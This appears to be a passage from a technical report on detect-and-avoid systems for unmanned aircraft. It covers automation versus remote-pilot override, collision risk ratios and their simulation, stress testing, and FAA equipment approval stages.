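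Link delay is a limited argument for letting the aircraft manoeuvre automatically, because automation removes the delay only from the response to a resolution advisory. The controller's ordinary instructions still have to reach the aircraft through the remote pilot. Diotalevi reports that ICAO's experts are checking whether current separation distances are large enough to allow for this delay, and that unmanned aircraft may need more room, especially around airports.

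The case for letting the aircraft manoeuvre without waiting is stronger when one pilot supervises several aircraft. If two of them receive advisories at the same moment and the pilot needs the 2.9 seconds measured in the ACAS Xu study for each, the response to the second comes after 5.8 seconds, which is too late even without counting the time needed to switch between aircraft. Simultaneous advisories should be rare, but the pilot could also be dealing with a fault on one aircraft when an advisory arrives for another.

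### Reasons to keep a person in the decision

A remote pilot may have information that the system lacks. During one simulated survey flight near Rotterdam, the DAA system predicted a conflict with an airliner on a nearby airway. The pilot took no action, knowing that the aircraft would make its next planned turn before the conflict could occur. The alert ended about 20 seconds later. The system had no data on its own aircraft's planned route, so an automatic response would have interrupted the survey unnecessarily.

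False alarms can be even more misleading. In another run, the radar first detected a light aircraft when it was very close but already moving away, and the pilot still heard "Traffic, Maneuver Now".

Automation could also interfere with the controller's work. In an earlier round of the same experiments, controllers had often begun to resolve a conflict by the time the DAA alert sounded. Bleakley and Sunil advise pilots in controlled airspace to wait briefly after a corrective alert and listen for an instruction.

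But all three examples involve well-clear alerts. They are good reasons to leave that function to the pilot, as DO-365 does. They are much weaker reasons to wait for the pilot on resolution advisories, which come later and already take precedence over the controller's instructions.

The best evidence for human judgement about resolution advisories comes from pilots' responses near terrain. Across NASA's three conditions, pilots deliberately went against 20 advisories, half of them because of a descent towards the ground. Better data could remove much of this problem. Smith and colleagues expect later versions of ACAS Xr to use terrain and obstacle heights, though the system would still need height limits that pilots accept.

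Accountability is harder to settle by experiment. The FAA wrote its guidance for crews responsible for people on board. Requiring a remote pilot to approve each advisory would identify who made the decision, but it would add little judgement if the pilot has five seconds, a command already filled in and a duty to comply. It would be clearer to hold the operator responsible for arming the function and the manufacturer for how it behaves. This would also cover a lost link, when the pilot cannot approve anything.

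### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had TCAS II. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and seconds later their TCAS II issued an advisory to climb. The crew followed the controller's instruction. The Boeing's crew also descended, following their own TCAS II advisory.

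The two systems had coordinated a safe pair of commands, but the aircraft collided after one crew obeyed its advisory and the other obeyed a controller's conflicting instruction. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS II cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both have it and both crews respond.

It is less clear that automation would have prevented the accident. An automatic response would have made the Tupolev climb unless the crew overrode it, and a crew that trusted the controller enough to descend despite the system's spoken command to climb might have done so. Überlingen is therefore better evidence for giving the advisory precedence over the controller than for automating the response. Both aircraft also had crews on board, so there was no link delay.

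Katz and colleagues also count TCAS II's reliance on a single projected future as a factor in the accident. TCAS II could already reverse a command when a pilot ignored it or followed a controller instead. Duncan Aviation's *TCAS 7.1 Upgrade* explains that a later version fixed cases where the reversal came too late or not at all. Automatic equipment also needs to be able to reverse its commands, because the other aircraft may still have a crew that goes the wrong way.

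### What an override can do in the time left

A remote pilot has little chance of judging whether an advisory is necessary before the manoeuvre starts. NASA's automation began to move the aircraft within a second, so the aircraft would already be turning or descending by the time the pilot had read the display and sent a veto.

The manoeuvre itself lasts much longer. In NASA's automatic condition, turns took 37 seconds on average, and climbs or descents took 40. That gives the pilot time to notice rising ground and stop a descent, which was the reason for most of the overrides. An override is therefore useful mainly for ending a manoeuvre that has become dangerous, rather than for deciding whether to begin one.

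The override also lets pilots stop an avoidance manoeuvre too soon. All four severe losses of well clear in the NASA study happened because pilots tried to return to their course too early. One was in the automatic condition, where the software would have waited. A control station could reduce this risk by keeping the override available but warning the pilot when the route back is still blocked.

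The pilot's reason for an override also matters. A pilot is justified in stopping a descent towards a hill, but doing so because the controller has said "climb" would repeat the mistake made at Überlingen.

Once the link has failed, the pilot cannot override the aircraft. An aircraft that may have to act alone therefore needs its own terrain data and a safe way to return to its route, because NASA's pilots most often had to correct problems with terrain and with the return to route.

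## How safe must the system be, and how is that shown?

Regulators judge a detect-and-avoid (DAA) system mainly by how much it lowers the chance of a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Most evidence comes from simulated encounters, because nobody can safely fly enough real ones. Flight tests then show whether the simulation resembles the real equipment.

### Two ratios

The risk ratio is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability in the same encounters without it. Suppose 20 in 1,000 encounters end in an NMAC without the system and 2 in 1,000 with it. The ratio is 2 / 20 = 0.1, so the system has removed 90% of the risk. A ratio above 1 means the aircraft would be safer with the system switched off. The loss-of-well-clear ratio is calculated the same way, using the probability that the aircraft fail to stay well clear.

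*RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2* (Serres, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a simulation study by MIT Lincoln Laboratory for the FAA's DAA safety case, divides each ratio into two parts. Unresolved risk comes from encounters that would have been NMACs without the system and still are with it. Induced risk comes from encounters that become NMACs only because the system intervenes, for example when the pilot climbs towards traffic that would have passed overhead.

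Neither ratio measures how often encounters happen. If the aircraft in the example has one encounter every 100 flight hours (an invented figure), it will have an NMAC about every 50,000 hours. In airspace with ten times as many encounters and the same risk ratio, it will have an NMAC about every 5,000 hours. Katz and colleagues put the chance that an NMAC is an actual collision below 1 in 10. But the NMAC volume is based on the size of crewed aircraft, and researchers have proposed smaller volumes for small drones.

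A system could achieve a low ratio by alerting at almost everything, so engineers also count alerts. In the Lincoln Laboratory runs with airborne radar and transponder-equipped traffic, the system issued roughly 900 to 2,100 alerts for every near mid-air collision (NMAC) that would have happened without it.

### The thresholds

The safety thresholds that matter most come from three sources. ASTM F3442 is the industry standard for small drones. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) comes from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, and Europe uses it for medium-risk operations. Annex 10 of the ICAO convention covers collision-avoidance systems on airliners.

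| Source | Situation | Highest risk ratio | Highest loss-of-well-clear ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3442 | Other aircraft broadcasts ADS-B | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| ASTM F3442 | Other aircraft does not | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| SORA | ARC-b (low air risk) | 0.66 | none |
| SORA | ARC-c (medium) | 0.33 | none |
| SORA | ARC-d (high) | 0.10 | none |
| ICAO Annex 10 | Other aircraft has no system | 0.18 | none |
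| ICAO Annex 10 | Other aircraft has one and responds | 0.04 | none |
| ICAO Annex 10 | Other aircraft has one but does not respond | 0.32 | none |

The ASTM figures come from the 2023 edition. ASTM has since issued a 2025 edition, so applicants should check the figures against the current text. SORA sets no ratio for ARC-a, the lowest level.

SORA's ratio of 0.66 leaves about two-thirds of the risk in place, but it applies where the operator has already shown that other aircraft are scarce, so the absolute risk may still be low. ICAO sets its limits for a standard set of encounters and a pilot who responds on time. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that put TCAS II well within those limits, with ratios of about 0.13 when the other aircraft has no collision-avoidance system and 0.016 when both aircraft have one and respond.

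A manufacturer can't directly compare a result from one of these rows with a threshold from another, because the encounters, the sensors and the pilot in the simulation can each change the ratio a great deal.

### Where the encounters come from

An encounter model is a statistical description of how two aircraft move when they are near each other. Engineers built the American models behind ACAS X from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They searched the tracks for encounters, extracted quantities such as speed, altitude and turn rate, and fitted Bayesian networks, which represent how these quantities depend on one another. The networks preserve patterns such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. One network generates the starting situation, and a second generates the motion of both aircraft step by step.

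There are two main kinds of model. A correlated model describes transponder-equipped aircraft in contact with a controller, whose instructions affect both flight paths, so the model generates the two paths together. An uncorrelated model describes aircraft flying by sight with no controller involved, so it generates each path separately and then places the two near each other.

The Lincoln Laboratory study used both, plus a third model for the area around airports, which combines radar data with ADS-B broadcasts collected by volunteers. Each correlated encounter lasted two minutes, with the closest approach after about 110 seconds. Uncorrelated encounters lasted four minutes.

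### How many encounters are enough

Monte Carlo simulation means generating a large number of random encounters, running each with and without the system, and counting the NMACs. The precision depends mostly on how many NMACs turn up. If n encounters each have a small probability p of ending in one, then:

relative standard error ≈ 1 / √(n × p)

Estimating the rate of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) with an error of 10% requires about 100 NMACs. If 2 in 1,000 encounters lead to an NMAC, that takes about 50,000 encounters, but if only one in a billion does, it takes 100 billion.

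Importance sampling reduces the work by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then weighting the results to correct for it. Suppose that one real encounter in 1,000 brings the aircraft very close together. An engineer can make these close encounters half of all those simulated. Giving each close encounter a weight of 1/500 and each ordinary one a weight of about 2 keeps the weighted average correct.

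Induced risk can make the estimates less certain, because if the system turns an ordinary encounter into an NMAC, that one case counts as much as a thousand of the others. This probably explains why some of the Lincoln Laboratory results are uncertain despite a million encounters per run. One run produced 834 NMACs, which without weights would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% either way. Its risk ratio was 0.11, with an actual interval of 0.09 to 0.18.

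Running more encounters reduces only this random error. If the model contains too few sudden turns, the result will be wrong even after a billion encounters.

### Searching for failures and proving their absence

Random sampling can miss an unusual failure, so engineers also look for failures deliberately. The simplest way is to vary the speeds, accelerations and miss distances by hand until the system performs badly. Adaptive stress testing automates the search with reinforcement learning. A program learns by trial and error as it searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. ACAS X was one of the first systems tested this way.

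The result is a list of plausible failures that engineers can study and fix. It is not an estimate of how often the system fails, and a search that finds no failures does not show that the system has none.

A formal proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, so it can rule out a mistake that millions of simulations would miss. It could show, for instance, that the system never advises a descent when both aircraft are flying level and the other is below. Researchers have tried to prove properties like this for neural-network versions of the ACAS X tables. But NASA's proofs for DAIDALUS assume that the other aircraft flies straight, and a proof doesn't establish how often real pilots do that.

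### The Lincoln Laboratory results

Serres and colleagues simulated three types of unmanned aircraft: a fast type that flies at up to 291 knots and climbs at 2,500 feet per minute, a medium type (200 knots and 1,500 feet per minute), and a slow type (110 knots and 500 feet per minute). DAIDALUS provided the well-clear guidance, and a simulated pilot chose the manoeuvres. The sensors had the errors and delays that DO-365 permits, so the results represent performance with the minimum acceptable equipment rather than typical performance.

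The table gives some of the risk ratios for Class 1 (DAA alone), Class 2 (DAA with TCAS II) and Class 8, which relies on a ground radar to detect traffic without a transponder.

| Equipment | Traffic | Fast | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1: airborne radar, transponder interrogation | En route, with transponder | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| The same plus ADS-B, altitudes in 100 ft steps | En route, with transponder | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
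| The same plus ADS-B, altitudes in 25 ft steps | En route, with transponder | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Class 2: airborne radar, transponder interrogation | En route, with transponder | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Class 8: ground radar, ADS-B | En route, with transponder | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Class 1: airborne radar only | No transponder | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Class 1: ground radar only | No transponder | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
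| Class 1: ground radar, transponder interrogation | Near an airport | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The slow aircraft has the highest ratio in every row. Adding TCAS II raised its ratio from 0.42 to 0.74, which is the most surprising result. Serres and colleagues suggest that the aircraft is too slow at the climbs and descents that TCAS II commands. For the fast and medium aircraft, the confidence intervals with and without TCAS II overlap when the sensors are radar and transponder interrogation.

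Adding a sensor did not always help either. With altitudes in 100-foot steps, adding ADS-B roughly doubled the medium aircraft's ratio. The increases for the other two types were within the margin of error. ADS-B worked well by itself, so the fault seems to lie in the tracking software. Its estimate of the other aircraft's vertical speed became erratic as it switched between sensors. This was an older version of the software, used because the new one sometimes kept following the radar after the radar had lost its target.

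Most of the risk with transponder-equipped traffic was induced. For the slow aircraft with Class 1 equipment, induced NMACs account for 0.37 of the 0.42. Controllers have already separated most of the traffic in the correlated model, so few encounters would have become NMACs without the system, and a manoeuvre has many more chances to do harm than good. Serres and colleagues acknowledge that many of their results may not meet the required ratios even with the most accurate sensors, but they consider the data sound for a worst-case assessment. That seems fair, but it means the table is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting how a well-built product would perform.

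Vertical errors increase the risk most. The study increased the ground radar's errors to see how much the system could tolerate. With the medium aircraft and transponder-equipped traffic, the ratio at the permitted error was 0.27. Quadrupling the error in horizontal speed raised it to 0.36, while quadrupling the error in vertical speed raised it to 2.17, more than twice the risk with no system. An error in vertical speed can make a climbing aircraft look as if it's descending, and the guidance then sends the pilot the wrong way. Against traffic without transponders, restricting the pilot to turns removed some of this risk.

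Delay also raises the risk, especially near airports. When the medium aircraft's alerts and guidance reached the pilot two seconds late, the ratio was 0.05. It rose to 0.20 at five seconds and 0.45 at 15 seconds. When Serres and colleagues interrupted the control link just as the first warning alert sounded, the ratio was 0.16 for a three-second interruption and 0.45 for a 20-second one. They concluded that the three-second limit in the link standard is acceptable because an interruption of that length raised the risk by less than 25%. That benchmark is a rough one from an earlier study, and it measures risk relative to an uninterrupted link, not against an absolute level of safety. These runs left out encounters in which DAIDALUS found no safe climb or descent, about 4% of those with an alert.

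The study did not cover small drones, ACAS Xu or equipment failures, and the other aircraft never had a collision-avoidance system of its own.

### When the equipment fails

A risk ratio from simulations that assume the equipment works is too optimistic if the equipment often fails. *UAS Surveillance Criticality* (Allen, Arnold and colleagues, 2016) examined such failures for the FAA. The study was project A6 of ASSURE, a university alliance that researches unmanned aircraft. Its main tool was a fault tree, a diagram that traces how failures of single parts can combine to make the whole system fail.

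The transponder proved to be the critical part in every class of airspace because several other systems depend on it. If it fails, an aircraft can disappear from both TCAS II and ADS-B at once. The airborne radar is the critical part for detecting traffic with no electronic equipment. Allen and colleagues recommended stricter reliability requirements for transponders in all airspace, and for ADS-B where controllers do not separate all traffic.

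In the fault tree, the estimated likelihood of total failure was one in a trillion or less, even with the other aircraft's ADS-B switched off. Switching it on lowered the likelihood about a hundredfold. Having TCAS II working on both aircraft as well did not give the lowest likelihood, because extra equipment adds ways to fail.

Figures this small are suspect because they come from multiplying the failure rates of many parts, and a single unrecognised common cause could make them wrong by orders of magnitude. The same project also collected field data on ADS-B reception from 642 aircraft over a week at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and 6.6% of the expected once-a-second updates did not arrive on time. Most of the gaps lasted under five seconds, but 16% lasted more than five minutes. Some of the long gaps were harmless, because three of the five aircraft that the researchers checked had flown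 out of range. A missed update is much less serious than total failure, but it does affect how well the system can track traffic.

The project also compared the air-pressure and satellite altitudes that aircraft broadcast. Of 1,155 aircraft that reported both, 121 showed a difference, and for 34 it exceeded 200 feet. Allen and colleagues warn that errors of this size could lead to a collision. That is true if a system compares one aircraft's pressure altitude with another's satellite altitude. If it uses pressure altitude for both aircraft, much of the difference cancels out, because the same weather affects both readings.

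### The pilot in the simulation

The simulated pilot in the Lincoln Laboratory study was based on earlier experiments with real pilots. On average, it takes 5 seconds to react, 11 to coordinate with the controller and 3 to enter the manoeuvre. Its turns vary in size, and some are too small. But it never returns to the original route, so the simulation omits the losses that real pilots cause by turning back too early.

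This pilot model also works only with DAIDALUS. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean presented one for ACAS Xu in *Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu* (2023). They note that an earlier published evaluation of ACAS Xu did not describe its simulated pilot, which makes its results hard to judge. In their model, the pilot reads the bands, chooses the nearest safe heading or vertical speed, and responds after a delay. The user can make the pilot ignore some of the guidance, or follow it only by turning or only by climbing and descending.

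*The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) then compares different models of the remote pilot in the same 72 encounters. In each, two unmanned aircraft equipped with ACAS Xu flew on a collision course at 120 to 140 knots. The table shows how often they failed to stay well clear of each other. Calling the controller added ten seconds to each pilot response.

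| What both pilots follow | Perfect sensors, no call | Perfect sensors, with call | Sensor errors, no call | Sensor errors, with call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-clear guidance, in both dimensions | 2.8% | 9.7% | 0.8% | 4.2% |
| Well-clear guidance, climbs and descents only | 12.5% | 23.6% | 4.6% | 13.5% |
| Well-clear guidance, turns only | 16.7% | 27.8% | 13.8% | 21.4% |
| Resolution advisories only, in both dimensions | 75.0% | not tested | 69.4% | not tested |

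With perfect sensors, aircraft with the same equipment lost well clear in 2.8% to 75% of the same set of encounters, depending on the pilot. These percentages are not risk ratios. Every encounter began on an exact collision course, and the researchers did not weight the encounters by how often they occur in real traffic.

Surprisingly, sensor errors reduced the losses, and one encounter suggests why. Two aircraft were flying at the same speed on courses 45 degrees apart, one climbing and the other descending. When the pilots responded slowly, the aircraft wove up and down a little and then passed each other. With quick responses, both aircraft kept turning away and back in step until the simulation ended, five minutes after they should have passed. Stroeve and colleagues call this a livelock. Adding sensor errors broke the symmetry and let the aircraft pass in seven of ten runs.

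Real pilots would probably notice the pattern and do something else, as Stroeve and colleagues point out, but an automatic system following the same bands might not. ACAS Xu does not coordinate its well-clear guidance between aircraft, so nothing in the guidance prevents a livelock. Stroeve and colleagues rightly recommend testing each system with a wide range of simulated pilots, because a manufacturer that reports one ratio for one simulated pilot leaves out much of the uncertainty.

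### Flight tests and monitoring in service

Flight tests can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. During the development of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, crews flew 279 scripted encounters in two major campaigns. The results exposed several faults and helped engineers correct the simulation. Airline pilots then flew with the system across the United States for nine months, which led to more changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking software.

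These flights could not have measured the risk ratio, because 279 encounters would produce fewer than one NMAC on average at a rate of 2 per 1,000, and test crews keep a safe distance throughout. ASTM has a separate test guide for small drones, F3705. Shared test methods make products easier to compare, but they don't remove the limit on how many encounters anyone can fly.

Once a system is in service, its operating record is also evidence of its safety. TCAS II and ACAS X broadcast a report every time they issue a resolution advisory, and the FAA and Eurocontrol collect and study these reports. The records from TCAS II showed where it alerted unnecessarily, and the developers of ACAS X used them to reduce such alerts considerably. An unmanned aircraft with only the remain-well-clear function issues no resolution advisories, so it produces no such reports. Its operator would have to record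 and share the well-clear alerts instead.

Showing that a system is safe by counting collisions would take far too long. Private and other light aircraft in the United States have about one mid-air collision per 4 million flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that unmanned aircraft collide less often, operators would have to fly them for about 12 million hours without a collision.

### Old traffic, new aircraft

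The encounter models describe how aircraft flew in the past, almost all of them with a pilot on board. This was a problem for Serres and colleagues, who needed encounters for unmanned aircraft. They generated ten million encounters from the correlated model and selected those with the speeds and climb rates they wanted. Too few matched, so they filled about 40% of each set with other encounters that were within the aircraft's limits but did not match the intended mix. MITRE, the research organisation preparing the safety assessment, reviewed and accepted the result.

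The study also tested how much the type of traffic matters. With only an airborne radar and the 2,200-foot well-clear cylinder, the fast aircraft had a risk ratio of 0.15 in uncorrelated encounters and 0.42 in correlated ones. For the slow aircraft, the ratio rose from 0.31 to 0.93, which means almost no protection. Correlated traffic closes faster, so the alerts come too late. Controllers have also already separated this traffic, so each induced NMAC raises the ratio more. The cylinder was not meant for correlated traffic, but the comparison shows what could happen if the traffic around a drone changes after its approval.

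Future traffic will differ in other ways. There is so little flight data for air taxis that modellers have had to rely on expert judgement. Encounters between two unmanned aircraft may become common, but old radar tracks contain hardly any. Stroeve and colleagues found the livelock only because they simulated two aircraft that both followed ACAS Xu's guidance.

These changes affect comparisons between designs less than they affect the ratios themselves. The slow aircraft did worst in almost every set of encounters that Serres and colleagues tried. The exception was a camera system at low altitude, where the fast aircraft did worst because the camera's errors grow with closing speed. A regulator can therefore be fairly confident that one design is safer than another, but much less confident that a design meets a threshold such as 0.18 in traffic that doesn't exist yet. For this reason, approval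 should depend on repeating the calculation as new flight data arrive.

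## How is the equipment approved for large unmanned aircraft?

A detect-and-avoid (DAA) system for a large unmanned aircraft goes through five stages of approval in the United States. An industry committee writes a standard, and the FAA adopts it in a Technical Standard Order (TSO). A manufacturer then obtains an authorisation to build units to that order. Next, the FAA approves the installation on a specific aircraft type. The last stage covers the operator and its crew training. The FAA renewed its orders for the equipment in February 2026, but it does not expect to finish its installation guidance until June 2028.

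Suppose a company wants to sell an ACAS Xu unit and a radar for a remotely piloted cargo aeroplane with a top speed of 200 knots.

### The industry standard

The company starts from a standard that it may have helped to write. Katz and colleagues explain that regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators and the unions of pilots and controllers agree on these standards by consensus, usually through RTCA and EUROCAE jointly.

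Unlike DO-365, the ACAS Xu standard prescribes the algorithms, which are written in the programming language Julia. EUROCAE's edition, ED-275, is 1,810 pages long and includes a set of test encounters with the expected results, which the company's unit must reproduce. The company may change a few settings, such as the height below which the system stops issuing resolution advisories. But the tests do not cover those changes, so the company would have to make its own safety case for them.

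Meeting DO-365 does not by itself show that a system is safe enough. RTCA records several concerns that committee members had about the original version, including the lack of a formal safety analysis to guide them and of an overall performance requirement from which to derive the detailed ones. The FAA's safety panel supplied part of what was missing, and the FAA uses the panel's analysis to decide what an aircraft must carry.

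### The FAA's 2026 orders

RTCA's standards have no legal force until the FAA adopts them, sometimes with additions or deletions. According to its March 2026 status report, the FAA signed two orders on 24 February. TSO-C211a covers DAA systems and is based on DO-365C, its first amendment, and the ACAS Xu standard. TSO-C212a covers air-to-air radar and is based on DO-366B. RTCA had published the ACAS Xu standard in December 2020, more than five years earlier.

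Unmanned Airspace reports that both orders are effective from 26 February 2026 until 24 August 2027, but the end date more likely applies to the orders they replace. FAA's *Air-to-Air Radar (ATAR) for Traffic Surveillance* (2025), the draft of TSO-C212a, allows new applications under the old radar order for 18 months after publication, and 24 August 2027 is exactly 18 months after the signature. The company could probably still apply under the old radar order until then, but the radar classes designed for ACAS Xu are new in TSO-C212a. Manufacturers with an authorisation under the old radar order may continue production.

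DO-365 divides DAA equipment into numbered classes, and one system can combine several. The company's unit is in Class 3, which uses ACAS Xu. Class 5 adds alerts and guidance for the area around an airport. The ACAS Xu standard covers only en-route flight, so a Class 3 unit built to it does not meet the airport requirements. In Class 6, a ground radar sends its tracks to a processor on the aircraft.

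These orders may soon be out of date. In September 2024, the FAA listed revision D of DO-365 as due by the end of that year and did not plan to put it into an order. RTCA now plans to publish the revision in December 2026, two years late. By December 2025, the FAA had decided to adopt revision D in another order, TSO-C211b. In June 2026, the FAA also assigned ACAS Xr to that order.

### The radar's range and the pilot's time

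The draft radar order defines five classes. The figures below could differ slightly in the final version.

| Radar class | Aircraft speed | Well-clear limit to protect | Delay | Turn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100 to 291 knots | Non-cooperative cylinder | 25 s | 1.5° per second |
| A2 | 40 to 200 knots | Non-cooperative cylinder | 25 s | 3° per second |
| A3 (small, low-power radar) | 40 to 110 knots | Non-cooperative cylinder | 25 s | 7° per second |
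| B1 (for ACAS Xu) | 40 to 200 knots | Full en-route limit | 25 s | 3° per second |
| B2 (for ACAS Xu) | Set for the aircraft | Non-cooperative cylinder | Normally 10 s | Set for the aircraft |

The delay starts when the radar must have detected the other aircraft and ends when the unmanned aircraft begins to manoeuvre. During that time, the system raises an alert, and the pilot chooses a manoeuvre, talks to the controller and sends the command. The 25 seconds match the pilot's and the controller's shares of the time budget behind DO-365.

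The turn rate matters because the aircraft also needs time to complete the manoeuvre. A turn of 30 degrees takes 20 seconds at the Class A1 rate but about four at the Class A3 rate.

In the earlier head-on example, with a closing speed of 320 knots, the aircraft get 2.2 nautical miles closer in 25 seconds and 0.9 miles closer in 10. The shorter delay therefore reduces the range the radar needs by 1.3 miles. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a radar that needs a range of 3.7 miles instead of 5 can detect the same target with about 70% less power, other things being equal.

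But ten seconds is too short for an average remote pilot to consult the controller. In NASA's ACAS Xu study, pilots took about 17 seconds to respond to a corrective alert, including the call to the controller. Ten seconds is enough if the pilot turns first and tells the controller afterwards, or if the aircraft follows a resolution advisory automatically. The FAA had earlier objected to short-range sensors because they left no time for the call, so Class B2 seems to relax that position for agile aircraft with ACAS Xu. The draft allows a different delay if the applicant justifies it.

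The company's aeroplane fits Class B1, which has the same speeds, delay and turn rate as A2 but must protect the full en-route limit. In the head-on example, the aircraft reach that limit when they are 3.2 miles apart, but they would not enter the non-cooperative cylinder until they were less than half a mile apart. The B1 radar therefore needs a longer range, and the company will probably have to find room for a larger antenna or supply more power.

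### Announced and silent failures

Before writing any software, the company has to know how serious a failure would be. Aviation regulators grade failures by their effect, from Minor through Major and Hazardous to Catastrophic. The draft radar order classes loss of the radar function as Minor. It classes the failure as Major if the radar stops detecting traffic without warning anyone or supplies false data.

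A pilot who sees a radar failure message can ask the controller for help, avoid airspace where gliders fly, or land. After a silent failure, the pilot sees an empty display and has no reason to do any of these things, and nothing triggers an advisory from ACAS Xu.

A collision over Brazil in 2006 showed how dangerous it can be when collision-avoidance equipment fails without alerting the pilots. In *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the FAA, Maggard (2023) recounts that the pilots of an Embraer jet did not realise that their transponder and TCAS II were not operating. Neither their aircraft nor the Boeing 737 flying towards them received an advisory. The Embraer landed safely, but everyone on the Boeing died. The FAA later tightened its guidance on such failures, but Maggard found that some applicants still rated a silent loss of TCAS II as Minor, or as having no effect on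 safety.

The classification determines how rigorously the company must develop its software under DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software. The table shows the usual software level for each kind of failure. ACAS Xa is the airliner version of ACAS X.

| Failure | Classification | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Radar: announced loss | Minor | D |
| Radar: silent loss or false data | Major | C |
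| ACAS Xa: false advisory | Major | C |
| ACAS Xa: missing or incorrect advisory | Hazardous | B |

DO-178C is mainly about the development process. The developer writes down what the software must do, traces each requirement through to the code and the tests, and keeps evidence of every step. Level D has 26 objectives, Level C has 62 and Level B has 69. At Level C the tests must also execute every statement in the program, and at Level B they must take every decision in the code both ways. (Whether a neural network can meet objectives like these is a separate problem.)

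Much of the cost of the radar's software therefore comes from the possibility of silent failure. Almost any fault in the tracking software could hide an aircraft, so most of that software will need Level C. The company can add a monitor that turns some silent failures into announced ones, but the monitor will normally need Level C as well.

The ACAS Xu unit may need Level B, since a missing or incorrect advisory could be as dangerous on a cargo drone as on an airliner. For TCAS II and ACAS Xa, the FAA accepts somewhat higher failure probabilities than usual at that level, because controllers also separate traffic and pilots can see and avoid each other. An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board to look out, so the FAA has less reason to make the same allowance for ACAS Xu.

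DO-254 sets similar requirements for custom electronics, such as programmable chips. Under the draft radar order, it covers complex custom hardware both on the aircraft and in the ground control station. The company must plan the work, verify the hardware and summarise the results. Simpler devices need less evidence. RTCA is revising this standard too, and in December 2025 the FAA expected the new version around 2028.

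The draft also requires security work if the equipment connects to an outside network, such as the internet. ED-275, the ACAS Xu standard, has no requirements aimed specifically at cyberattack, so the company cannot rely on it for this work.

### Authorisation to build the unit

The company tests the radar against DO-366B and shows that it can withstand conditions such as heat and vibration. It then sends the FAA a statement of conformance, the test report, the software and hardware summaries, the manuals and a description of its quality system. The FAA's authorisation covers the design and its production. A foreign manufacturer applies through its own aviation authority and receives a letter of design approval instead.

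The company can depart from a requirement if it shows that its alternative is equally safe. It can also include functions that the order does not cover if it declares them and shows that they do not interfere with the unit's other functions. An authorised unit may still have known software faults. The manufacturer must summarise these for whoever holds the approval for the aircraft, who can then judge whether they matter in that installation.

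### Approval on the aircraft

The radar's manual must include the sentence "Installation of this article requires separate approval." The FAA grants this approval through a type certificate, which covers an aircraft design, or a supplemental type certificate, which covers a modification to that design.

The authorisation shows that the unit met the standard in the manufacturer's tests. It does not cover whether the propeller blocks the radar's view, whether the aeroplane can turn at the assumed rate, whether alerts reach the control station in time, or how well the crew will respond.

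Under EASA's proposed guidance for European equipment approvals, a manufacturer that does not know which aircraft will carry its unit may declare an assumed failure classification, but a particular installation may change it. For example, a silent radar failure may be Major on an aeroplane that mostly flies where every aircraft needs a transponder, but it could be more severe on one that regularly crosses an area full of gliders. If so, software developed to Level C might not be good enough for the second aeroplane.

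The FAA advisory circular *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (2017) explains how to obtain approval for a TCAS II installation. DAA on unmanned aircraft has no equivalent yet. In March 2026 the FAA expected to complete one by 30 June 2027, but by June 2026 it had postponed that date by almost a year. The circular will refer to revision D of DO-365, which partly explains the wait. An applicant who installs a unit built to revision C may therefore find that the eventual guidance is written for a newer standard.

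Until then, the cargo aeroplane's manufacturer has to settle these questions with the FAA case by case. They usually do this in an issue paper, which records how the FAA and one applicant will deal with a particular problem. This lets projects go ahead before the circular is ready, but the next applicant may have to argue the same points.

### The operator and its crew

Katz and colleagues describe the last stage of approval for airliners, in which the FAA publishes separate guidance for pilots and controllers. Operators of unmanned aircraft have less guidance to follow.

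RTCA assumes a single remote pilot in its description of DAA operations, but the training for a particular system may divide the tasks differently, according to GlobalSpec's extract. The cargo operator might have one person watch the traffic display and another talk to the controller. The operator would then have to show that the two can still respond in time, because one pilot did both jobs in NASA's experiments.

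### Who has approval so far

The FAA's 2026 status reports track the orders, not the units that manufacturers build to them. The FAA lists individual authorisations in an online database, the Dynamic Regulatory System. A new order may not attract any applications. When Maggard spoke in September 2023, nobody had applied under the first order for ACAS Xa, which had been in effect since February 2020.

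Reliable Robotics, a Californian company and prospective applicant, has published detailed results. It has flown a Cessna Caravan, a single-engined cargo aeroplane, with nobody on board. In its September 2025 report to the FAA, the company said it had not applied for a certification project, partly because several key technologies had not been validated.

The FAA had paid the company to test a DAA system around the airport at Hollister, California. In August 2025 the Caravan flew 56 encounters, mostly with a Cessna 182 and a few with a small drone. A prototype processor on board ran ACAS Xr and received tracks from ground radars by radio, as in Class 6. A safety pilot aboard the Caravan handled the avoidance. The remote pilot had instructions not to follow the advisories and instead recorded in a survey whether each would have worked.

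The remote pilot controlled the Caravan in 36 encounters and judged that 31 of them needed an alert or guidance. The system gave appropriate guidance in 21 of those 31 (68%) and gave neither an alert nor guidance in four. The pilot rated the timing as too late in eight cases and somewhat late in six, and never as too early. In one encounter the guidance would have taken the Caravan towards rising terrain.

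These results do not show that ACAS Xr itself is unsafe. In laboratory tests with simulated tracks, the same set-up had given timely and appropriate guidance. In flight, it relied mainly on a prototype transponder interrogator that could not measure direction and was often wrong by thousands of feet in distance and hundreds of feet in altitude. The survey also recorded a pilot's opinion rather than a measured risk ratio.

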